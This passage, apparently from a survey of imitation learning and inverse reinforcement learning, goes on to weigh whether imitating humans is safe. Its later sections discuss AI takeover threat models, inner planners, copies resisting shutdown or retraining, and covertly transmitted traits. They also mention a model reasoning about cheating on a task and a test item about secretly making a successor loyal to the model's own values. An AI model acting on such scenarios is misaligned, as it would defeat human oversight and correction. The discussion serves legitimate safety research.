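Their driving experiment has a similar example. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five, including one whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. He was in collision 6.0% of the time, and the learned controller 5.4%. The controller's reward weight for collisions was slightly positive, although the driver hadn't been trying to hit anyone.

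### IRL followed by RL matches occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved a more general result, which doesn't need a list of features. They work with a cost c(s, a), which is a reward with its sign reversed. Their RL step finds the policy

RL(c) = arg min_π { −H(π) + E_π[c(s, a)] }

Here E_π is the expected discounted total when policy π acts, and "arg min" means the policy that makes the expression smallest. H(π) is the policy's entropy, added up along the trip with the same discounting, so between two policies of equal cost the less predictable one wins. Their IRL step finds the cost function

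IRL(π_E) = arg max_c { −ψ(c) + min_π[−H(π) + E_π[c(s, a)]] − E_{π_E}[c(s, a)] }

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. This chooses costs that are low for the demonstrator and high for everyone else. The function ψ penalises some cost functions more than others, so that IRL doesn't fit the accidents of a small sample. Running the two steps in sequence gives

RL(IRL(π_E)) = arg min_π { −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) }

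The symbols ρ_π and ρ_E stand for the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, here without the factor (1 − γ). The function ψ*, the *convex conjugate* of ψ, measures the gap between them:

ψ*(x) = max_c { Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) − ψ(c) }

It is the largest difference in total cost between the two policies that any cost function can produce, after subtracting the penalty for using that function. The final formula doesn't contain any particular cost function. IRL followed by RL gives the same policy as searching directly for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's.

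If ψ is constant, so that no cost function is preferred, the match is exact. IRL can raise the cost of any situation-action pair that the robot visits more often than the demonstrator does, so the process settles only when their visit frequencies agree. Because an occupancy measure identifies its policy, the robot ends up with the demonstrator's policy in every situation she visits.

This theorem is the best evidence that IRL is imitation, but it applies only when both occupancy measures come from the same environment. It covers a robot that learns a reward in one building and optimises it there, but not a robot that optimises the learned reward in a different building.

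### Adversarial imitation

Exact matching is useless with a small set of recordings, because it forbids the learner to enter any situation that they happen to leave out. A different ψ gives a softer comparison. Ho and Ermon show that apprenticeship learning, with an added entropy term, is the case in which ψ is zero for costs built from the listed features and infinite for all others. They then choose a ψ for which the gap becomes the best score that a classifier can achieve:

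max_D { E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_{π_E}[ln(1 − D(s, a))] }

D(s, a) is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. Up to a constant, this score is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates between training the classifier and training the policy. The learner makes some trips, and the classifier is trained to distinguish them from the demonstrator's. RL then adjusts the policy, using ln D as the cost. For a pair that the learner visits twice as often as the demonstrator, the best classifier gives D = 2/3 and a cost of −0.41. For a pair that the demonstrator visits four times as often as the learner, D is 1/5 and the cost is −1.61. Training pushes the learner towards the second pair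 because its cost is lower.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true cost functions. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed about as many trials in the environment as training the demonstrators had. It saves on demonstrations, but a robot that learned this way in a real building would often collide with things.

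### Three things to match

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats cloning, online imitation and IRL as ways of matching *moments*, the averages of certain functions, between learner and demonstrator. IRL and GAIL match total reward over whole trips, while cloning and online imitation match the *value* of actions, meaning the total reward that follows from taking an action in a given situation. Since nobody knows the true reward, the learner has to match the averages for a whole class of candidate functions, including the one it matches worst.

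| Method | What it matches | What it needs | Most it can fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | the value of actions, in the demonstrator's situations | recordings | 2εT² |
| Online imitation, such as DAgger | the value of actions, in the learner's situations | trials and a demonstrator on call | εHT |
| IRL and adversarial imitation | the reward of whole trips | recordings and trials | 2εT |

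T is the number of steps, ε is the remaining matching error, and each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from any mistake, much like u in DAgger's bound. For ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and H = 5, the table's bounds are 2,000, 5 and 2, the first of which is again vacuous.

IRL seems to get the best bound without asking the demonstrator anything, but its ε can be much harder to keep small. Suppose one wrong step sends the robot over a cliff, where it stays. All the time at the bottom counts as a mismatch with a demonstrator who never fell. To keep ε fixed as trips get longer, the robot has to make the wrong step less often, in proportion to 1/T. Swamy and colleagues conclude that reward matching, like online imitation, doesn't reliably avoid compounding errors when recovery is impossible.

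Matching whole trips can also require a much larger search. If each of 10 steps offers 4 moves and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) trips to consider. Choosing a move separately at each step of the demonstrator's trip involves only 40 options.

*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) describes all three as ways of reducing a divergence from the expert's behaviour. On this view, IRL is a kind of imitation that compares trips instead of single actions. The paper uses "online" for GAIL and "interactive" for DAgger, so the meaning of "online" changes again here.

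### Christiano and Shah on what IRL is for

Paul Christiano reached a similar view in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital essay about training AI systems safely. He compares his own proposal for imitation with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and finds an essentially perfect correspondence. He describes their reward function as a classifier that recognises the human, and each round of RL as a search for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the human. He concludes that the method "directly imitates the expert's behavior", including every quirk that a linear function of the features can measure.

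Christiano adds that the method can never do better than the expert. This is true of the mixture of policies that matches the expert's features, but not of every policy the method produces along the way. The courier robot's second policy, for example, avoids carpet on all its trips. If the courier crosses carpet only through carelessness, an engineer who selects this policy gets a robot that does better than the courier. Abbeel and Ng accordingly promise performance comparable to the expert's or better.

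His main worry is that imitating someone may be harder than doing the task as well as she does. In a video game, for example, a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. The classifier then uses the stars to identify human play, so the learner keeps trying to collect them when it could have matched her score by other means. He suggests that the player identify what distinguishes her play from the learner's and avoid it, in this case by not collecting stars.

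Rohin Shah counts most work on IRL as narrow value learning. He adds that researchers often present IRL explicitly as an imitation technique, and that early algorithms try to match the features of the demonstrations, not to exceed them. On this view, the reward is meant to help the learner generalise from fewer examples.

One reply to Shah is that a learner of limited ability may behave differently, however many examples it gets. Suppose a person handles half her parcels by a simple method and half by an intricate one that the robot can't reproduce. A clone attempts the intricate method half the time and does it badly. A robot trained by IRL can learn that the simple method earns an acceptable reward and use it for every parcel. This robot copies her less closely than the clone does, but it is probably a better courier. So even when the aim is to match the demonstrator, Ho and Ermon's equivalence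 holds only for a learner that can do so.

### When the reward outlives the demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng justify learning a reward function by the common belief in RL that it is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but their guarantee does not cover transfer. An agent that optimises an inferred reward in a new environment may do things that no demonstrator has done, which is the argument for not calling IRL imitation.

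GAIL's classifier can't serve as such a reward. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best classifier gives D = 1/2 for every pair, so every action costs the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classifier a different form, from which a reward can be extracted:

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

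Here D is the probability that a step came from the demonstrator (the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention), and s′ is the next situation. The engineers keep the function g as the reward and discard h, which estimates how promising each situation is in the training environment.

The split is necessary because, at a perfect match, f equals ln π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes that action, so f only restates her policy. A robot that maximised f in a new building would try to repeat her old moves. Much of f reflects the old layout, for example that a certain doorway is a good place to be because the office lies behind it, and h is meant to absorb this part. If the true reward depends only on the situation, and the environment is deterministic and sufficiently connected, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

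In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze by going round the left of a wall. When the wall was moved so that the agent had to go round the right, only adversarial IRL (AIRL) with a reward restricted to depend only on the state, g(s), reached the goal consistently. The other methods kept sending the agent down the blocked path.

They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Retraining it on the AIRL reward taught it to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, although none of the demonstrations included crawling. Its average score was 130.3. GAIL's policy, which had run almost perfectly on four legs, scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. Training on the true reward reached 315.5, so the inferred reward was useful but far from perfect.

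The restricted reward was more portable, but it performed worse when the environment stayed the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, it led to a score of 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for an AIRL reward that could also depend on actions and 1,642.8 for GAIL. A reward that may depend on actions can capture more of what the demonstrator did, which helps the learner copy her but makes the reward harder to transfer to a changed environment.

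Fu and colleagues call IRL a form of imitation learning and say that GAIL isn't IRL. One could defend their usage by saying that the crawling ant imitates the demonstrator's goal, but then "imitation" would cover any agent whose goal came from a person, however it pursues that goal. We could no longer infer anything from the word about what the agent will do.

### Matching rewards and kept rewards

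A more useful distinction is whether the system discards the inferred reward after matching or keeps it as a goal. A *matching reward* is used to find differences between the learner and the demonstrator. A *kept reward* continues to direct the system or train it further after the comparison with demonstrations has ended.

The difference matters because matching corrects errors in the reward. Suppose the courier's building also has a carpet-free loop of 40 steps, which she never uses. Under the absurd weights of +0.71 per step and −0.71 per tile, the robot's second policy would be to walk the loop, which scores 28 points against 7 for her usual route. Because its trips would then look nothing like hers, the algorithm would change the weights in the next round to about −0.06 and −1.00, under which her usual route is best. If the engineers had instead kept the first weights and sent the robot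 to a building with such a loop, it would walk all 40 steps on every trip, because the algorithm would no longer be comparing its trips with hers.

| Method | The inferred reward | Safety argument available | Main gap in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | changes each round, then discarded | the robot does about what the demonstrator did, as far as the features show | anything missing from the features |
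| Adversarial imitation | a classifier, discarded after training | a good copy acts like the demonstrator, even after its own small mistakes | differences the classifier misses, and harm during trials |
| Reward transfer, as in AIRL | kept and optimised in new surroundings | the reward is also right there | any error that optimisation can exploit |
| Assistance games | kept as an uncertain estimate, updated in use | the robot has reason to ask and to accept correction | a true reward that is not on the robot's list |

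Apprenticeship learning and adversarial imitation are therefore close to narrow imitation, although training them requires trials that cloning avoids. That argument also holds only within the training environment. GAIL's ant failed when it had only two working legs because it kept using a gait that no longer worked, and a clone would probably fail the same way. Such a failure is usually better than competent pursuit of the wrong goal for a robot in a corridor, but it would be worse for a robot that has to keep moving to avoid a lorry.

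Reward transfer counts as imitation only in the broad sense, and it can't be justified by arguing that a person would have done the same. Its justification depends on the reward being accurate in situations nobody demonstrated. An assistance robot is even further from imitation. It learns from what people do, but AssistanceZero, for example, placed blocks that its user had not yet placed, and it would have been a poor assistant if it had only copied her.

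Whether a reward is a matching reward or a kept reward depends on how it is used, not on the algorithm that produced it. The weights that Ziebart and colleagues learned from taxi drivers are a matching reward when a program uses them to predict where drivers will go in Pittsburgh, but a kept reward when a self-driving car plans its routes in another city by maximising the reward they define. Some cases are intermediate, including most recent work on language models.

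### Language models

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning and is not meant to infer a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) nevertheless proves that the fine-tuning objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token.

We can infer little from this equivalence about whether the model has goals. If RL includes the entropy term that Ho and Ermon use, any policy is optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of its own probabilities. Even a coin-tossing program has an implicit reward in this sense. But Li and colleagues then extract the reward from the fine-tuned model and use it for reinforcement learning. They report that the resulting models consistently beat the fine-tuned ones on instruction-following tests. This reward is a kept one, because it stays fixed while the model moves away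 from the policy that the reward came from.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to fine-tuning. It writes IRL as the usual log-loss training plus an extra term that links the model's estimates at successive tokens, so training takes account of how each token affects later ones. Engineers can adjust the term's weight. The paper reports better performance and more varied text, though the method is more complex than log-loss training alone.

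Other methods learn a reward and a policy together, as GAIL does. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) proposes this as an improvement on fine-tuning with the same demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a reward to separate the demonstrations from the model's own text while the model learns to mimic the demonstrations. It also says that the model can depart from the demonstrations in line with the inferred intent, and lists this as an advantage. These aims differ, because a model that fully mimics its demonstrators doesn't depart from them on the same prompts. If it departs from them on other prompts, its safety depends on whether the intent was inferred correctly.

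Imitation can also cover only part of a model's output. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is the probability that a judge model assigns to an answer being a reference sample, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers. The training data for this stage contains no examples of reasoning, so the model learns its reasoning through RL, which reinforces whatever leads to such answers.

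*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Despite the title, the demonstrations in its main experiments came from a language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. The paper's method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: a score for helpfulness, a score for harmlessness, the length, and the shares of several topics. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the answers of the model being trained. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. RL then trains the model to increase this reward, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

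Another language model compared each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with the original. The figures give the share of comparisons that the trained version won, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | not reported |

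With plenty of demonstrations, the learned reward helped when added to fine-tuning but was a poor replacement for it. With only 500, PARED alone did better than fine-tuning alone. Adding PARED after fine-tuning also helped a different small model, Gemma 3-4B, whose win rate rose from 50.1% to 61.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a rival method that directly trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own saved answers, reached 82.0% after fine-tuning on the 4,000 demonstrations, so part of PARED's advantage may come simply from using the model's own answers. The judge chose the better answer, not the one more like GPT-5.1's, so a higher win rate doesn't prove closer imitation.

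The last row of the table is the most relevant to the distinction between matching and maximising. The method in that row maximises the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores that PARED uses, and it left the fine-tuned model worse than before. PARED's classifier also uses squares and products of the eight numbers, so its reward can peak at the demonstrators' typical level. For example, an answer can lose points for being too long as well as too short.

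Wiliński and colleagues refit the classifier during training, which makes PARED's reward mainly a matching one. If the demonstrations are longer than the model's first answers, a classifier trained only once may keep rewarding length even after the model's answers have become longer than the demonstrations. A refitted classifier can learn that length no longer identifies a demonstration, or that it now identifies the model. They also use a fixed classifier to choose the best of 16 answers from another model, and the chosen answers won 58.2% of comparisons with a randomly chosen alternative. Here the reward is a kept one, but it is optimised very lightly, because the model wrote all 16 answers without being trained on the reward. In both uses, the reward leaves out whatever the eight numbers don't capture, such as how readily the demonstrators admit uncertainty.

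## Whether a faithful copy of human behaviour would be safe

Most of the failures described so far come from poor copying. For example, a clone brakes when a dashboard light comes on, or a classifier overlooks something the demonstrator always did. If better methods fixed all of these failures, the system would do what people do, and its safety would depend on how people behave and how much power the system has.

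### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter argue that a good enough copy would very probably not cause human extinction. Their preprint was circulating by April 2024, and the journal *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced supervised learner, trained to imitate humans, will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenceless.
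3. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
4. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not do this.

Supervised learning pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, which Cohen and Hutter regard as a fundamentally safe target. They therefore want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to show, step by step, how training would miss that target. They reject six attempts to do so, most of which involve an inner planner that takes over the imitator.

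The claims about control and extinction can be written as two factors:

P(control and extinction) = P(control) × P(extinction | control)

For every human so far, the probability of taking total control has been practically zero. Suppose instead that one person in 100 would take total control if offered it, and that one in 1,000 of those would then let everyone die. The chance that a random person offered control would do both is 1 in 100,000. The numbers are invented, but by this arithmetic the argument can still hold if some people would seize control.

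The conclusion applies only to extinction that follows a takeover, not to accidents, crimes or misuse. A faithful copy of a careless courier will sometimes block a fire exit, and a copy of a swindler will defraud people. The argument also assumes supervised training on human behaviour, so it covers behavioural cloning and online imitation with a human teacher, but not a language model that RL has since changed.

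### Why the argument doesn't cover an inferred reward

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with RL agents and other long-term planners, which engineers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. An agent that infers a reward from human behaviour and then maximises it still belongs with the planners.

Suppose the courier robot could deliver faster by locking everyone else out of the corridor. The human courier has never done this, so a good imitator gives it a probability close to zero. A planner that maximises an inferred reward chooses actions only by their effect on that reward. It may correctly predict that no human courier would lock the doors and that her colleagues would be furious, but those predictions don't affect its choice unless the reward accounts for them. Cohen and colleagues warn that the results can be very bad when an RL agent's reward differs,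 even rarely, from what its designers want.

The argument applies at least partly to methods that use a reward only to match the demonstrator's behaviour, such as GAIL, which also aims to make the learner indistinguishable from the demonstrator. But once engineers keep a reward and optimise it in a new environment, the fact that no human has ever taken over the world is no reason to expect that the agent won't.

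### Running many fast copies

In 2019, Cohen asked whether human imitators could prevent other people from building a dangerous AI. In Cohen's scenario, a group of people would live in a house with a computer that showed them images, videos and other files, and they would respond at the keyboard. A learner would learn the group's policy from these responses, and its operators would stop the training once they were satisfied with the copy. The operators could then run many copies, each much faster than a person, on tasks such as writing code, monitoring computers, hacking and managing other copies.

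Cohen wasn't sure how many copies this would take. He was fairly confident that 7 billion would be enough, because there would be roughly one copy to monitor each person. He thought that 1,000 might do, or even ten if they could earn money to pay for more computing, but he wasn't ready to defend such low figures.

Critics replied that people are mostly harmless when nobody has much more power than anyone else, but may not stay that way when they gain power. A copy that manages thousands of others might develop its own ambitions. It might also realise that it is a copy, which no demonstrator has ever experienced. Cohen answered by asking what the real people would do if the operators called them in at that moment. If the demonstrators were well-adjusted, he didn't expect them to kill everyone, however strange things became. He also thought people could keep human-level copies under control,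 because the operators would decide what the copies saw and could reward them very cheaply.

Under that answer, some of the danger comes from the operators instead. Cohen compared their position to a dictator's dream, and one critic worried that such power could corrupt their values. Cohen also recognised that the copies might feel imprisoned if they had experiences. He hoped that choosing the training data carefully could avoid this.

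A fast copy also works under conditions that no employee faces. In one version of the proposal, the learner calls in the real people whenever it expects to learn a lot from their next action. They can't read everything a much faster copy has done, so they might review its last hundred actions and continue from there. The learner then becomes a faithful copy of people who don't remember the earlier work and rely on notes, not of a programmer who remembers writing the program. Cohen accepted this but thought such a copy could still do competent work.

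Running many copies changes the risk even if every copy is perfect. Suppose one person in 100,000 would abuse an opportunity. If a company copies 100,000 different people and gives each copy that opportunity, the chance that at least one copy abuses it is about 63%. If the company instead runs 100,000 copies of one person, they will tend to make the same decision in the same situation, so if that person is dishonest, there may be no honest copy to report the others. Speed also makes supervision harder. At 100 times human speed, a copy does a year's work in less than four days, and a supervisor reading at normal speed can check only a small part of it.

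### What people would do with total control

The most direct objection to Cohen and Hutter is that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. Plenty of people have wanted more power than they could get. The historical record therefore doesn't show what someone would do if taking over the world became easy. An imitator with much greater abilities than any human would be in that position, with no human data from it to imitate.

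One answer is that we don't need the record to support the claim about extinction. A ruler who let humanity die out would lose her family and friends and probably her own life, and nobody would be left to admire her. So we have good reason to think few people would choose this, even though no one has had the choice.

Defenders of the argument also point out that people usually gain power gradually, so an imitator that suddenly seized it would be acting out of character, and that there would probably be many imitators, which could check one another. These answers are weaker. People may gain power slowly only because they can't gain it faster, and imitators check one another only if none is much stronger than the rest and they don't all have the same goal.

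The objection shows that P(control) may rise with ability, but it does much less to weaken the claim that P(extinction | control) is small. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction therefore holds up better than any conclusion about tyranny, since a ruler who would never kill everyone might still refuse to give up power. If an imitator is safe mainly because it is no more capable than a person, making it more capable removes that protection.

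Engineers can reduce the risk by choosing whom to copy. A courier company, for example, can leave out the recordings of a driver who steals parcels. But it has no recordings of how its drivers behave when they have total control, so it would have to judge their characters from how they behave in ordinary life.

### Human drives in a more capable system

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think that a language model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up drives reflected in that writing, such as the desire to stay alive, without anyone having specified them. They warn that human-like drives combined with superhuman abilities could be dangerous. They add that training on human feedback makes the problem worse, because it rewards outputs for their effects on the people who rate them.

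Michael Cohen co-wrote both this paper and the argument that imitation is probably safe. The two positions are compatible. A copy of a person who fears death is about as dangerous as that person if it has her abilities and opportunities. With far greater abilities, it might find ways to protect itself that she never had, and her past behaviour doesn't show that it wouldn't use them.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system, the *Scientist AI*, that makes predictions without imitating people. It estimates the probability that a statement about the world is true. Before training, a program converts most ordinary text into records of who claimed what, and when. If someone wrote "I would do anything to survive", the program records that this person wrote it on a certain date. The system learns to explain why people write such things, rather than learning to write them as a language model does.

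Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. A further check, the guardrail, compares the predicted odds of harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds is too large. For example, if answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

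The paper gives requirements for the program that converts the text, but not a finished algorithm. Its safety theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and it does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. The proposal identifies a real weakness in copying human text, but it is still unclear whether engineers can build the alternative.

### Carlsmith on human-likeness

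Some writers fear the opposite problem, that AIs won't be human enough. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, that these AIs will most want a world that people would find worthless, and that superintelligent AIs will be able to create it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, examined this argument in a talk in December 2025.

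He thinks training on human text makes AIs more human-like than the argument suggests. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but the animals had no concept of it and so couldn't aim at it. A language model has representations of good and bad, and of many kinds of human character, before anyone trains it to be an assistant, and further training can build on these. For example, models trained to write bad code have started to behave badly in other ways, as if they had inferred what sort of person would write it.

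Carlsmith still considers alien motives plausible. He shows a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which it keeps repeating odd phrases such as "disclaim marinade". But the task was part of reinforcement learning, so the example is weak evidence about a system that has only learned to imitate.

He mainly argues that an AI's similarity to humans doesn't determine whether it is safe. He wouldn't trust even a human with unlimited power over the universe, and an AI with odd motives may be safe enough if it follows instructions and doesn't try to take power in the situations it actually meets. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which makes some mistakes no person would make but still works well on most new pictures.

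People are a poor model for one kind of safety because they don't generally let others shut them down or rewrite their values. A faithful copy might resist both. Carlsmith is interested in AIs that act as conscientious objectors, refusing to take part in something terrible without resisting retraining or shutdown. A human might also refuse, but few would then accept being retrained.

An AI's situation would also be very abnormal for a human. People test it constantly, alter its mind through training and give it little say in its work. Carlsmith notes that some safety measures that may suit an AI would be unethical to use on a person, and a human-like system might react to them as a person would. Demonstrations from people with ordinary jobs and rights don't show how a person would react to being treated this way.

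Carlsmith also argues that engineers should avoid giving an AI dangerous new options while making it more capable. He compares the AI to a working copy of someone's brain. Engineers could get to know this person well before giving him an important job, but it would be a mistake to give him the job and an intelligence-enhancing drug at the same time, because they would have tested him only without the drug. Likewise, an imitator's record as an assistant at human speed is better evidence about how it would do a new task at that speed than about what it would do after a large increase in ability.

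### Fiction about AI in the training text

So far "a copy of human behaviour" has meant a copy of what people do, but language models copy what people write, including stories in which characters commit murder and computers plan world domination. Even a perfect copy of a gentle novelist at work will therefore write a villain's threats.

In his 2022 story "It looks like you're trying to take over the world", Gwern Branwen imagined how this might lead to disaster. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, a text imitator comes to treat its recent actions as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as it predicts such stories go, with the AI taking control and wiping out humanity. They note that Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

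They reply that the training data really did come from humans on Earth, so there is little support for the hypothesis that the imitator is inside a story, unless someone gives it text that starts one (as people have deliberately done with ChaosGPT). They add that even if the imitator does continue such a story, a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. Writing that the machine seized the power grid doesn't seize it, even if the author's document is connected to the internet.

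The reply works well for extinction, because no story contains a plan that would achieve it, but less well for smaller harms. Human authors know how to write a blackmail letter or the commands that delete a company's files, and a model connected to an email account or a terminal can send the letter or run the commands. A model that has learned from both novelists and security engineers may also fill in working details of a fictional machine's plan that the novelist could not, so a story can be harmful even if the plan in it is incomplete.

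In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in the training data changes how a model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

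Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action when told it was an AI assistant.

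| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. The effect of bad examples was small and didn't carry over. Each question has two options, so a model that chose at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad AIs may have had no clear preference, rather than a preference for the bad action. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices well below that of the ordinary model, which suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm.

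All four models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time in the covered situations, while the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained with extra stories of bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though they report that other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in bad behaviour.

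The models were small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting over a long task. The test measured what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model would do with access to real tools. Even so, the experiment supports a milder version of Branwen's worry, that a model can pick up expectations about AIs from its training text and act on them when told that it is an AI.

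This is a problem for the argument from human behaviour, because no human demonstrator has ever been an AI assistant. When the prompt says "You are an AI assistant", the relevant human behaviour is mostly people writing about AI, and the model copies how they expected an AI to behave. Engineers who want the model to act like a decent person would have to add examples of an AI doing so, and the results with good examples suggest that a fairly small share of the training text can be enough. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of the training before fine-tuning produced most of the benefit, so engineers don't need to start training again.

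### When the teacher is another model

Many systems now learn from text that another model wrote, and Cohen and Hutter's claims about human history don't apply to such a teacher. An imitator may also copy traits of the teacher that nobody can see in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how subliminal learning experiments work. An instruction gives a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then does an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence "845, 778, 982", and its answers don't mention cats. A student model fine-tuned only on those answers sometimes picks up the obsession. It may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

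Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's service, and they also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma-3-4B-it. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, engineers may be able to avoid the effect by training in another way. They can't easily check this for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

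A fondness for cats is harmless, and the effect doesn't appear every time. But a company could pass on a worse trait in the same way, even if it read every line of its training data and removed anything objectionable. When the demonstrator is a model, the company therefore has to examine the model as well as its examples.

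## Whether training to imitate could produce a dangerous planner

A company can choose its demonstrators and training text carefully and still not know what kind of program the training has produced. Two networks with the same outputs get the same log loss, even if one computes what a person would do and the other searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. A part of a trained network that runs such a search is an *inner planner*, which many papers call a "mesa-optimiser".

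Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation depends on human behaviour being a safe target, so it would be undermined if training produced an inner planner with other aims. They answer five arguments that something like this might happen. They had to reconstruct some of the arguments from blog posts and a tweet, and some of the original writers were only raising a possibility.

### Optimal planning may be simpler than human planning

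Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a network that copies someone's decisions well should learn something like the process that produced them, including the planning. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and a small error in a planning process could be dangerous. For example, a courier may plan only as far as the end of today's deliveries, while a network that imitates her learns to plan deliveries without a time limit. Unlike the courier, the network would then have a reason to stop anyone from ever switching it off, because it could make no more deliveries once it was off.

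Krueger said he was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that mistakes in copying a person might be fairly harmless, and that engineers might be able to restrict the network to solutions that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the danger as being that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world first to make sure of success. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell the two apart. They add that it would not be simpler to assume that people act like humans in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few.

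The effect of the data is easy to calculate for an idealised learner that prefers short descriptions. Suppose the courier's way of planning takes 20 bits more to describe than unlimited planning does. The learner then starts with odds of about a million to one against the courier's way. Suppose also that, on some occasions, the courier's way gives her actual move a probability of 0.8 and unlimited planning gives it 0.1. Each such occasion multiplies the odds in favour of the courier's way by 8, so after seven of them it is the more likely. Moves that both predict equally well do not change the odds, however many the recordings contain.

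Cohen and Hutter's reply works best against the most extreme planners. A planner that would seize the building at the first opportunity acts differently from the courier on every trip, so the learner would soon rule it out. But if the courier looks a day ahead, a planner that looks a month ahead might act differently from her only in situations that nobody recorded.

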